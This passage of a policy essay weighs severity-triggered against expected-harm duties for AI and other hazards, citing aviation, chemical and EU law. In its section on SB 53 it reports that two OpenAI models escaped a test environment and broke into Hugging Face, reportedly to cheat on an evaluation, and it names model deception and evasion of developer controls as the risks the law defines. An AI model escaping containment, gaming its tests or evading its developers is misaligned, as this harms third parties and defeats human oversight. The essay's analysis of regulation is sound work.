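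The think tank LawAI (2023) welcomed the draft but asked OMB to extend the analysis to catastrophic and existential risks, including those far in the future, and to say more about irreversible outcomes. Febrizio and colleagues reviewed the final text section by section and record no such additions.

### The withdrawal in 2025

The revision applied to proposed rules starting in March 2024 and lasted less than a year. An executive order in early 2025 required OMB to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, which OMB did that February. Robinson noted in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the companion Circular A-94, which covers federal spending, had at first survived despite its similar content. OMB's director, Vought (2025), then replaced it with a 1992 version in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*.

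US regulatory analysis in 2026 is still based on the 2003 text. An agency could therefore run the $500 million break-even test, but it would normally count the loss at its average value, without the extra weight the 2023 version allowed for ruinous losses.

Another order may discourage agencies from analysing such risks at all. Under the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), officials should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or the scenario is "otherwise pertinent". Its example is a climate scenario that assumes more coal use than recoverable reserves would allow. It is reasonable to object to an impossible assumption, or to a worst case that officials present as the likely one. But a rare catastrophe is highly unlikely by definition, and an analyst who multiplies the loss by 1 in 10,000 has already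 accounted for its low probability.

The order leaves some room. The word "pertinent" is broad, and agency heads decide how far the order applies to national and homeland security, which could well include an engineered pandemic. The order also requires officials to document how uncertainty affects their models, which should favour reporting a range instead of a single guess. The administration went further on climate in August 2026, when, according to The Daily Wire's *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares for Real-World Policy*, it barred agencies from using worst-case projections as the baseline for regulation. An agency can still list a worst case with its own small probability, if officials keep it separate from the baseline.

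### Impact assessment in the EU

The European Commission assesses the impact of its own major proposals under its Better Regulation Guidelines and an accompanying toolbox. The guidelines do not require an option's monetary benefits to exceed its monetary costs. Officials compare options by effectiveness, efficiency and coherence with other policies. They may use cost-benefit analysis or other methods, such as multi-criteria analysis, which scores each option against several aims without converting everything into money. The recommended discount rate is 3 percent, the lower of the two American rates.

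This flexibility helps with harms that are hard to price, such as damage to elections or to children's rights, which a strict cost-benefit test might leave out. It is less helpful for a rare catastrophe, because multi-criteria scores, like a risk matrix, can hide a tenfold rise in the chance of an attack. Officials can still calculate a break-even probability, but the comparison of options does not require it.

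The guidelines also apply only to what the Commission proposes. It published its impact assessment for the AI Act in April 2021, before the duties for general-purpose models were added during negotiations with the Parliament and the member states. The assessment therefore does not compare the cost of Article 55's duties with the harm they might prevent.

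## Choosing between duties triggered by severity and duties weighted by expected harm

Whether the example provider should spend $500 million a year on safeguards (all its figures are invented) depends on how likely an attack is. Legislators can avoid that question with a severity-triggered duty, which applies once a possible harm is severe enough, whatever its estimated probability. A duty weighted by expected harm requires a company to do more as probability multiplied by severity rises. The DSA comes close to this second approach by requiring proportionate measures after an assessment of severity and probability.

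### Aircraft that must survive any single failure

The certification rules for large aeroplanes combine the two designs. In Europe, and since 2024 in the United States, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, and no single failure may cause it. Official guidance sorts failures by their effect and sets a ceiling for each category:

| Effect of the failure | Highest average frequency |
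| --- | --- |
| Major: smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous: a few people seriously injured or killed | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

These ceilings roughly follow expected harm. At their ceilings, a hazardous failure that killed 3 people and a catastrophic one that killed 300 would each cause an average of 3 deaths per 10 million flight hours. The one-in-a-billion figure is based on rough estimates. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the resulting rate of 1 in 10 million equally among them.

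The single-failure rule applies regardless of probability. If a valve's failure would bring down the aircraft, the design needs another barrier, even if the manufacturer calculates that the valve will break only once in 10 billion hours. This protects passengers if the calculation is wrong.

Duties triggered by severity can fail when a hazard is rated too low. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that could push the nose down relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had rated a false activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, so the ban on single failures did not apply to it. False activations contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

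### Chemical plants and tonnes of chlorine

The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012 bases an operator's duties on the quantity of dangerous substances on site. An operator with 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes, the operator must also write a safety report and an emergency plan. For ammonia, the limits are 50 and 200 tonnes. The same duties apply regardless of the quality of the operator's tanks or its safety record. The directive uses tonnage as a proxy for the severity of the worst possible accident, and inspectors can check it against delivery records.

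Operators cannot avoid the stricter duties by keeping several substances just below their limits. For substances with the same kind of hazard, they divide each quantity by its limit and add the fractions. A site with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of ammonia has a total of 15 ÷ 25 + 100 ÷ 200 = 1.1. The stricter duties apply because the total is above 1, although neither substance reaches its own limit.

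Severity determines who has to do the analysis, and the operator then considers both severity and probability in doing it. The safety report must describe the possible major accidents, with their probability or the conditions under which they would occur.

### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets thresholds by what a model can do, much as the Seveso Directive sets them by tonnes of chlorine. Providers must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, always include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and estimate when their models will reach the next one. Tiers are compulsory only for the four specified systemic risks, so a provider could judge a risk to media pluralism by expected harm if tiers did not suit that risk.

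The provider decides where the tiers lie. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that although providers set their own level of acceptable risk, fixing it in advance stops them from adjusting it just before a release.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrates such tiers. A model reaches the chemical and biological tier if its guidance significantly raises a non-expert's chance of making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Nobody can observe this directly, so METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it scores about as well on biology tests as models whose developers have already taken precautions. A model reaches the cyberattack tier if it has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Test scores predict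 deaths much less precisely than tonnes of chlorine do.

For harmful manipulation, METR's draft has only a note that developers should define a measurable tier. Of the specified risks, this is the most like aggregate harm, and a tier is hard to define because the damage depends as much on how many people a model reaches as on how persuasive it is. A model that persuaded only 1 in 1,000 people would look harmless in a test, but by talking to 1.4 million of Elena Lasconi's voters it could have switched the 1,372 votes needed to change who reached Romania's 2024 presidential run-off. The Code still requires a tier. One that combined persuasive ability with expected reach would fit better, and the Code allows this, since providers may use risk estimates and other measures in addition to capabilities.

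Signatories must also judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. Capability tiers don't help much with that, because nobody has a rule for adding them up the way the Seveso Directive adds fractions. A model that falls just short of the tier for each of the four risks passes on all four.

### The thresholds of two developers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. For cybersecurity, Critical means the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

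In August 2026 the company reported that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, after further tests, the company concluded that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold, and that it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. None of these decisions depended on an estimate of how many attacks Astra would cause. Uncertainty counted in favour of caution, whereas in an expected-harm calculation it could have supported a low estimate as easily as a high one.

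Anthropic's thresholds used to work in a similar way. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy originally defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the model might have reached the level for helping novices make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite in February that dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with outside review. The old safety levels are now in an appendix of notes.

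A defender of the change can argue that a company that stops alone only lets less careful rivals take the lead. This is a serious argument against bright lines that a company sets for itself, but a much weaker one against bright lines in a law that binds all the companies.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without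 meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes their own capability thresholds and safeguards. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models in internal use, normally every three months.

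The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same definition, with the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion, but does not count falls in share prices as damage. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers there will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

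The states decide what counts as a catastrophe, but each company decides which model abilities would signal one. Moses (2026) observes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California has no substantive standard a model must meet before release. The severity trigger therefore imposes a duty to plan and disclose, which is much lighter than the ban on single failures in aircraft.

The words "foreseeable and material" also make probability relevant, but the law gives no figure for how likely a harm must be to meet them. A company that estimated the yearly chance of an attack at one in a million might argue that the risk was not material. A court would then have to consider that estimate, although the 50-person threshold seemed to make such estimates unnecessary.

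### Both designs applied to the example provider

The table compares a trigger based only on severity, with no materiality test, to a hypothetical rule that applies when expected harm exceeds 5 deaths or death-equivalents a year.

| Invented risk | Expected harm a year | More than 50 deaths in one incident? | More than 5 expected deaths a year? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack killing 100,000, yearly chance 1 in 10,000 | 10 | yes | yes |
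| The same attack, yearly chance 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001 | yes | no |
| Accident killing 45, yearly chance 1 in 5 | 9 | no | yes |
| Content harm | 10 | no | yes |
| Content harm, ten times as large | 100 | no | yes |

The severity trigger applies to the attack at any probability but never to the content harm, because no single incident of that harm involves more than one person. Over ten years, the provider's harmful content would cause 10,000 serious injuries, equivalent to 100 deaths. The trigger would still not apply if it counted serious injuries alongside deaths, as California does.

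An earlier draft of SB 53 had broader wording, which MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes as covering a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Recommending harmful videos for a year is arguably a course of conduct. But the draft also required the harm to involve a dangerous capability, which ordinary recommendation software does not have.

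### Why a bright line may beat a better calculation

Suppose ten companies run models as dangerous as the example provider's, each with a true yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of enabling the attack. Each makes an honest estimate that is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. About five will report a chance of 1 in 100,000, or one expected death a year. The rule based on 5 expected deaths will exempt them, although their models are as dangerous as the rest, while the line at 50 deaths will cover all ten.

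Companies also have a reason to prefer the low estimate, since the high one could cost them $500 million a year. The provider's plausible range for the attack runs from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100, and nobody could prove that an estimate near the bottom of that range was dishonest. Two auditors would probably agree that an engineered pandemic could kill more than 50 people, but they might well disagree about whether its yearly chance was above 1 in 20,000, the level at which expected deaths reach 5. The argument is weaker for content harm, because counts of harmful views limit how low a company can plausibly set its estimate.

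A company may still be tempted to avoid duties triggered by a bright line. It can test half-heartedly whether a model has reached the line, or rewrite the tier. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Both states can also penalise a company for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to write an undemanding one. A line is hardest to manipulate when someone outside the company sets it and measures against it, as inspectors do with chlorine.

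### Cliffs, wasted effort and the choice of 50

Duties triggered by severity start abruptly at a threshold. California's death threshold excludes an accident that kills 45 people, even if it is likely to happen within five years, but covers an extremely unlikely attack that could kill 60, subject to the materiality test.

In the first year of California's AI safety law, SB 53, an incident fell below a sharp threshold of this kind. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death,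 bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit.

The law requires companies to plan for harms that could be catastrophic, which makes sense for events that have never happened. Its incident reporting duty, however, depends mostly on harm that has already occurred. This is a poor use of a severity threshold, because a regulator would hear little until a catastrophe happened and would not learn of the near misses that might have warned of it. Reporting should depend on how bad an incident could have become, or simply on whether a model got out of its test environment.

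*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and evaluate models. It also quotes an executive who suspects that costly rules would hold back smaller competitors. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued the company in November, blaming a lack of safeguards. Two days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed that the state set baseline standards itself, widen incident reporting, require independent testing throughout development, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The legislature would have to act on most of these recommendations.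 If it did, the severity trigger would lead to binding limits as well as disclosure.

Ignoring probability can also waste a great deal of money. If the attack had a yearly chance of 1 in 10 billion, safeguards costing $500 million a year would cost at least $50 trillion for each death prevented. At 1 in 100, the top of the provider's range, they could prevent a death for $500,000. A pure severity trigger treats the two cases alike. The defence is that assessors can seldom tell the cases apart. That is true of engineered pandemics, but less true of threats that need many rare conditions at once, which a rough estimate would be enough to set aside.

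The number is also hard to justify. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, the same as METR's example tier, but the final law uses 50. An attack that killed 75 people would therefore be a catastrophe under the law but not under METR's tier. The choice hardly matters for the provider's attack, because 100,000 deaths are far above either figure. It matters much more for cyberattacks on hospitals or the release of a small amount of poison, where the plausible death tolls are close to the threshold.

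### Duties that depend on wrongness

Aggregate harms can also lead to absolute duties. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material has no minimum number of images, and the DSA forbids online platforms to show minors adverts based on profiling, however small the effect of each advert. These rules are as strict as any duty triggered by severity, but they do not depend on the size of the harm. Each abusive image wrongs the child it depicts, and most people would reject the idea that enough benefit to other users could make up for that.

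That reasoning doesn't apply to most of the harm from the provider's content. A video about extreme dieting is usually lawful, most people who watch it come to no serious harm, and some viewers may be trying to recover from an eating disorder. Banning every such video would silence people who have done nothing wrong. Legislators have to weigh the harms against the drawbacks of a restriction, and whether EU law would allow an absolute limit on these harms depends on whether the limit is proportionate.

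### Combining the two designs

The Seveso Directive suggests one hybrid, in which severity determines who must analyse a risk and adopt minimum safeguards, and expected harm determines what more they must do. The example provider would have to remove dangerous biology from its training data and teach its model to refuse certain requests, because an attack could kill more than 50 people. Whether it also had to buy the $500 million safeguards would depend on the mean of its probability estimates, about 1 in 920 a year. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), summarising a meeting of experts on risk tiers, favours tiers that link a model's hazardous abilities to quantified expected harm, with systematic qualitative modelling where it cannot be quantified. This would make it clearer why each tier is set where it is, but would also bring back the uncertain probabilities that tiers were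 meant to avoid.

Aviation's single-failure rule transfers well to AI. A regulator could require that no single failed safeguard be enough to enable a mass-casualty attack. A provider could not then rely only on its model's refusals, because one trick might get past them, so it would also need account checks or monitoring. An auditor could switch off each safeguard in turn and see whether the others stopped test requests, without estimating how often real attackers would try. Theft of the model's files would count as a single failure, because a thief can run the model without any of the safeguards on the company's servers.

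Passing the auditor's test would not show how much risk remained, because an attacker skilled enough to get past the refusals is also more likely to get past the account checks.

To cover aggregate harm, legislators could keep a bright-line threshold but apply it to a year's total injuries instead of those from a single incident. Suppose a duty applied to any service that contributed to more than 50 serious injuries in a year. Given the plausible range of injury rates, the provider's 100 million harmful views cause somewhere between 100 and 10,000 serious injuries a year. Even the lowest figure is above 50, so the duty would apply whichever plausible rate is right, and the company could not avoid it by choosing a low estimate from that range.

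A threshold of 50 injuries a year would cover most very large services, since even a tiny injury rate produces that many among enough users. The DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users is a similar stand-in for the scale of possible harm, just as 10²⁶ operations is a stand-in for dangerous abilities. A yearly injury count is therefore more useful for deciding who must assess and reduce harm than for deciding how far they must go. A provider that cut its injuries from 1,000 a year to 100 would still be above the threshold, and only a duty weighted by expected harm would give it credit for preventing the other 900.

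## Applying proportionality and precaution under EU law

When EU judges review a limit on what minors see, or an order to withdraw an AI model, they require the restriction to be proportionate. If scientists can't yet say how dangerous something is, judges also apply the precautionary principle, which governs how much evidence the authorities need before they act.

### Three questions about a restriction

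The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on a right only if a law provides for them, they leave the essence of the right intact, and they are proportionate. The General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), a judgment on Amazon's duties under the DSA, breaks the proportionality test into three questions:

- Is the measure suitable, meaning that it can help to achieve an aim of general interest?
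- Is it necessary, or could a measure that restricts rights less achieve the aim equally effectively?
- Is the burden out of proportion to the aim, given how important the aim is and how seriously the measure interferes with the right?

A milder measure rules out a stricter one only if it would work "equally effectively". If it would work only half as well, the stricter measure can still be necessary, and judges move on to the last question. That question resembles cost-benefit analysis, except that judges do not convert the two sides into money.

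Judges ask these questions more or less strictly depending on who took the decision and which right it limits. When legislators make political, economic and social choices that involve complex assessments, judges strike down a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". The General Court told Amazon that, under this standard, a company can't win just by showing that legislators had a milder option.

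The DSA and the AI Act also apply proportionality to companies' own obligations. Article 35 of the DSA requires proportionate safeguards. Under recital 86, proportionality depends on the provider's economic capacity and on avoiding unnecessary restrictions on the use of the service, so a richer company can be expected to do more about the same risk. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the measures in codes of practice must be proportionate to the risks and take their severity and probability into account. The preamble to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI repeats this requirement and also recognises the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that cannot be fully assessed with the available data.

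Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request safeguards from a model provider only if its evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The same article lets it restrict or withdraw a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", without mentioning a substantiated concern. A judge would probably still require at least as much evidence for restriction or withdrawal, since these are the heavier measures.

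### The Commission's conditions for precaution

The EU treaties mention the precautionary principle as a basis for environmental policy but do not define it. The *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out how the European Commission intended to use the principle. The document is not binding, but judges have drawn on it since.

Officials should start with a scientific evaluation that identifies the possible harm and the uncertainty in the findings. Politicians then decide whether to act, because the level of risk a society accepts is a political choice. According to CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, the Commission accepted that authorities may sometimes be right to do nothing, or to take only non-binding steps.

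If politicians act, the measure should meet six conditions. It should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, consistent with similar measures already in place, and based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. Officials should also review it as the science develops and be able to say who must produce the missing evidence. The Commission accepts that risk can rarely be reduced to zero, so a total ban is not automatically the right response.

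Consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that their products are safe. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Communication, explains that authorities taking precautionary action may also require a producer to prove that a product is not dangerous, but only case by case.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

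The leading case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, withdrew the authorisation for this use of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. The ministers feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, leaving doctors without a last resort against some hospital infections. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

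In 1999 a judge refused to suspend the ban on the antibiotic additive while the case ran. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judge's reasons were that a transfer of resistance could not be ruled out and that its consequences for public health would be very serious. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld the ban in September 2002. Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002) reported the judgment together with a parallel ruling on another of the four antibiotics.

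*Precautionary Principle*, a review of the court's case law, quotes two passages of the judgment that still set the limits of precaution. Authorities do not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", but they may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that has not been scientifically verified. The available data must adequately support the existence of the risk.

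The evidence that met this standard was incomplete. Researchers had found resistant bacteria in farm animals and in people, and in a Danish experiment resistance had passed between bacteria inside live rats. Nobody had shown that animal feed had made any patient's infection untreatable. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The judges allowed the ministers to depart from this advice only for reasons of at least equal scientific standing. The ministers had such reasons partly because they could rely on findings in the committee's own report.

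The ban was also proportionate because farmers could raise animals without these antibiotics, the regulation provided for a review by the end of 2000, and protecting public health outweighed Pfizer's losses.

### A fungicide, a fuel additive and a weedkiller

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has since applied the same standard where scientists had no agreed way to measure the danger.

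*Afton* (C-343/09), decided in July 2010, concerned MMT, a petrol additive containing manganese. A 2009 directive limited manganese in fuel to 6 milligrams per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. Legislators were worried about human health and damage to engines and exhaust-cleaning equipment. They had no reliable test of what burning MMT does to people, and the directive required the Commission to develop one. Afton, which makes MMT, argued that the limit lacked a scientific basis and amounted to a ban. The Court upheld the limit. The data were too poor to determine the size of the risk, but real harm remained possible, and legislators would revise the limit in light of the Commission's assessment.

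*Gowan* (C-77/09), decided that December, concerned fenarimol, a fungicide suspected of disrupting hormones. The Commission approved it for only 18 months and only for certain crops. Gowan, a pesticide company, objected that the scientific assessment had found the fungicide's use acceptable. International experts had not finished developing tests for hormonal effects, so the Commission could not say how serious the danger was. The judges held that the concerns were more than purely hypothetical and that the short, partial approval was a proportionate response.

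In *Blaise* (C-616/17), decided in 2019, the complaint was instead that EU law was not cautious enough. French activists, on trial for damaging containers of glyphosate weedkiller in shops, objected that the EU's pesticide regulation lets manufacturers supply the safety studies themselves. *Fact or Fiction*, a case note, discusses what the precautionary principle demands of legislators who design such a procedure. The Court held that they must ensure that authorities have enough information to assess the risks when they decide, and found that the regulation did so. The applicant has to show that a product is safe. Authorities must compare the applicant's studies with the most reliable other science, consider the combined effects of a product's ingredients, and not accept brief tests as proof of long-term safety.

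The burden of uncertainty falls on different parties in the four cases. In the antibiotics case and in *Afton*, the authorities needed some scientific support before restricting a product already on sale. Under the pesticide rules, a company needs support before it may sell a product. For AI models, the burden is again on the authorities, because the AI Act has no general system of prior approval for them.

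*Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) compared EU laws and judgments with the Commission's guidance. It found that judges followed the guidance fairly consistently, by requiring plausible evidence of a hazard, while legislators did so less reliably. Laws on catastrophic AI risk may also depart from the guidance, because legislators write them under pressure and judges may not examine them for years.

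### What Amazon and Zalando could not prove

Amazon asked the General Court to annul its designation as a very large online platform, arguing that the DSA's duties for such platforms were disproportionate for an online shop. The court agreed that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, since they may cost a great deal and require complex technical changes, but held that the interference was justified.

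Amazon first argued that shops cannot cause systemic risk because, unlike banks, they do not form a connected system through which failure can spread. The General Court replied that the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population. A shop that reaches 45 million people can expose many of them to dangerous products, whether or not it is connected to other shops. Amazon gave no evidence for its claim that dangerous products would not spread faster on a larger platform, and it did not estimate the cost of changing its computer systems. The judges added that protecting consumers can justify even significant costs for some companies.

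The General Court held that even if large marketplaces had checked their products effectively so far, they could still expose many people to illegal content in future. The same reasoning would apply to a model provider that points out that nobody has yet used its model for an attack.

The judges accepted the number of users as a sufficient sign of risk because the legislators' choice was not manifestly wrong, and nobody in the case calculated an expected harm. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, sees this as strong support for a flexible kind of proportionality review, familiar from banking law, in which regulators act early against companies whose size lets them do great harm. That seems a fair reading, but the judgment covers duties set by legislation. If a regulator ordered a single company to withdraw a single model, the judges would want to see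 the evidence about that model.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025) reports that Zalando, an online fashion shop, had lost a similar case two months earlier. Zalando's site counts as a platform only where it offers goods from other sellers. According to RPC's *European Commission dismisses Zalando's VLOP appeal under the Digital Services Act*, nobody could identify which of its 83 million users had seen information from those sellers, so the judges counted them all. They rejected Zalando's proportionality argument because dangerous or illegal products could reach a significant part of the EU's population.

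MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists six grounds for Zalando's appeal, including that the judges reversed the burden of proof. That complaint has some force, because the lack of data about users counted against Zalando. Amazon has also appealed, as Tar (2026) reports in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The Commission has appealed against the Amazon judgment too, although it won. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), it argues that the General Court should not have let Amazon challenge some of the DSA's provisions in this way. If the Court of Justice agrees, companies may have to wait until the Commission enforces a duty before they can challenge it as disproportionate.

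In another case of this kind, the General Court on 14 October 2026 dismissed a challenge from the company behind Stripchat, a pornographic site (Baldari, 2026, *Il Tribunale UE conferma*). InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists legal certainty and equal treatment among the issues in that judgment, but not proportionality, so the judgment probably adds little on burdens.

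### Limiting what minors are recommended

Suppose the example provider, whose figures are invented, wants to stop recommending videos about extreme dieting and self-harm to its 5 million users who are minors. These users could still search for the videos. A filter recognises 80 percent of harmful views and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones. For simplicity, assume that all 100 million harmful views a year come from recommendations.

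The Charter recognises the protection of children as an aim, and the limit is clearly suitable for achieving it. It would stop 80 million harmful views a year, and the provider doesn't need to know the exact injury rate to expect fewer injuries. The evidence that such videos harm some children is incomplete, but it comes from studies of real children and is well beyond conjecture.

The provider also has to know who is a minor, which can mean checking everybody's age. In June 2026 the Court of Justice considered a French law that requires pornographic sites to do this. France may, under certain conditions, impose the checks even on companies based in other EU countries, according to Koever (2026), in *Frankreich darf Pornoseiten zu Alterskontrollen zwingen*. The companies had argued that only their home country could regulate them (SCL, *CJEU clarifies limits of platform neutrality and cross-border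 regulation*, 2026). A provider that acts under Article 35 of the DSA must also justify the checks' intrusion on adults' privacy.

Necessity is harder to judge. A milder measure would cap flagged recommendations at two a week for each minor instead of removing them all. The average minor gets about 108 flagged videos a year, of which about 100 are harmless, so the cap would hardly affect that child's feed. It would affect the 50,000 most exposed minors, who each see 1,000 harmful videos a year. If flagged videos arrive evenly through the year, the two measures compare as follows:

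| Invented measure | Harmful views stopped | Harmless views stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop all flagged recommendations | 80 million | 500 million |
| Allow two flagged recommendations a week | 37 million | 23 million |

Whether EU law favours the full limit or the cap depends on how repeated exposure causes harm. If only minors who see more than 500 harmful videos a year are injured, both measures prevent all the injuries, because even the most exposed minors see only about 300 under the cap. The cap is then equally effective and much less restrictive, so the full limit is unnecessary. If each view carries the same 1 in 100,000 chance of injury, the full limit prevents 800 injuries a year and the cap prevents 370. The cap is then less effective, and the provider has to weigh the 430 additional injuries the full limit prevents against the 477 million additional harmless videos it withholds.

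This balance is the hard step, and it depends most on how reliable the filter is. With the full limit, about 86 percent of the videos that the provider withholds are harmless, because harmless videos are so much more common than harmful ones. The mistakes would also be concentrated on a few subjects, because a filter for dieting videos will confuse them with advice on recovering from an eating disorder, sports nutrition and health education. If such subjects make up 1 percent of the harmless videos that minors watch, 500 million mistakes would remove half of what the service recommends to them on those subjects. Lowering the rate of false flags from 0.5 to 0.01 percent would cut the mistakes to 10 million and make the full limit much easier to defend.

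In 2022 the Court of Justice rejected Poland's challenge to a copyright rule that leads platforms to filter uploads, although it said that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The provider's limit is milder than an upload filter, since nobody loses a post and minors can still search. But most of these videos are lawful, so each restriction is harder to justify than removing an illegal copy of a film.

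In the Amazon case, the General Court accepted a rule requiring large platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. It did so partly because the rule concerned commercial speech, which authorities have more latitude to regulate, and partly because customers could switch back to the profiled version. A teenager's video about illness is not commercial, and minors using the provider's service could not switch the limit off, so judges would probably examine both points more closely.

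Given these figures, the provider should start with the cap and end recommendations entirely only for a narrow group of videos, such as instructions for self-harm, that the filter rarely mistakes for anything else. It could randomly assign some minors to the cap alone, end the recommendations entirely for others, and compare the two groups' wellbeing. The results would not establish the rate of serious injuries, but they might show whether the first few videos do any harm.

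### Holding back a model that might help an attacker

Suppose the Commission considers ordering the provider not to release its next model because the model might help someone start an epidemic. No one would dispute the aim of preventing this. But the Commission must show that the risk is more than hypothetical before the three proportionality questions arise, and its case is most likely to fail at this step.

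Under EU law, a risk can be more than hypothetical even if the harm has never happened. Pfizer lost its challenge to the EU ban on virginiamycin in animal feed, although nobody could point to a patient the additive had harmed. The judges wanted evidence for the steps between the use of the additive and harm to people. For an AI model, the evidence for such steps is uneven. Novices did much better on computer-based biology tasks with AI, but the largest laboratory trial was inconclusive. Experts' estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic are opinions that nobody can verify.

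A judge might well accept the computer tasks as evidence that the danger is real for some models, but the forecasts alone look closer to conjecture. It would be awkward for the Commission to rely on the favourable study and ignore the laboratory trial, although under the antibiotics case it may prefer one body of evidence if it gives reasons of equal scientific weight. One good reason would be that the models in the laboratory trial are out of date.

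The best evidence would come from tests of the model in question. Researchers could turn off its safeguards and test, with harmless materials, whether it helps beginners complete the laboratory steps that most people failed in the earlier trial. A positive result would play roughly the same role as the rat experiment did for virginiamycin. It would establish one step in the causal chain, but not how many people would try or how many would succeed.

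The standard concerns the quality of the evidence, not the size of the probability, so a well-supported risk of 1 in 1,000,000 could pass while a guess of 1 in 100 could fail. The provider's range from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 therefore does not answer the judge's question unless the assessors explain which steps in the scenario rest on tests and which on imagination. A loss of control is even harder to support. The first step has been observed, because OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026, but the steps from there to a mass killing have not.

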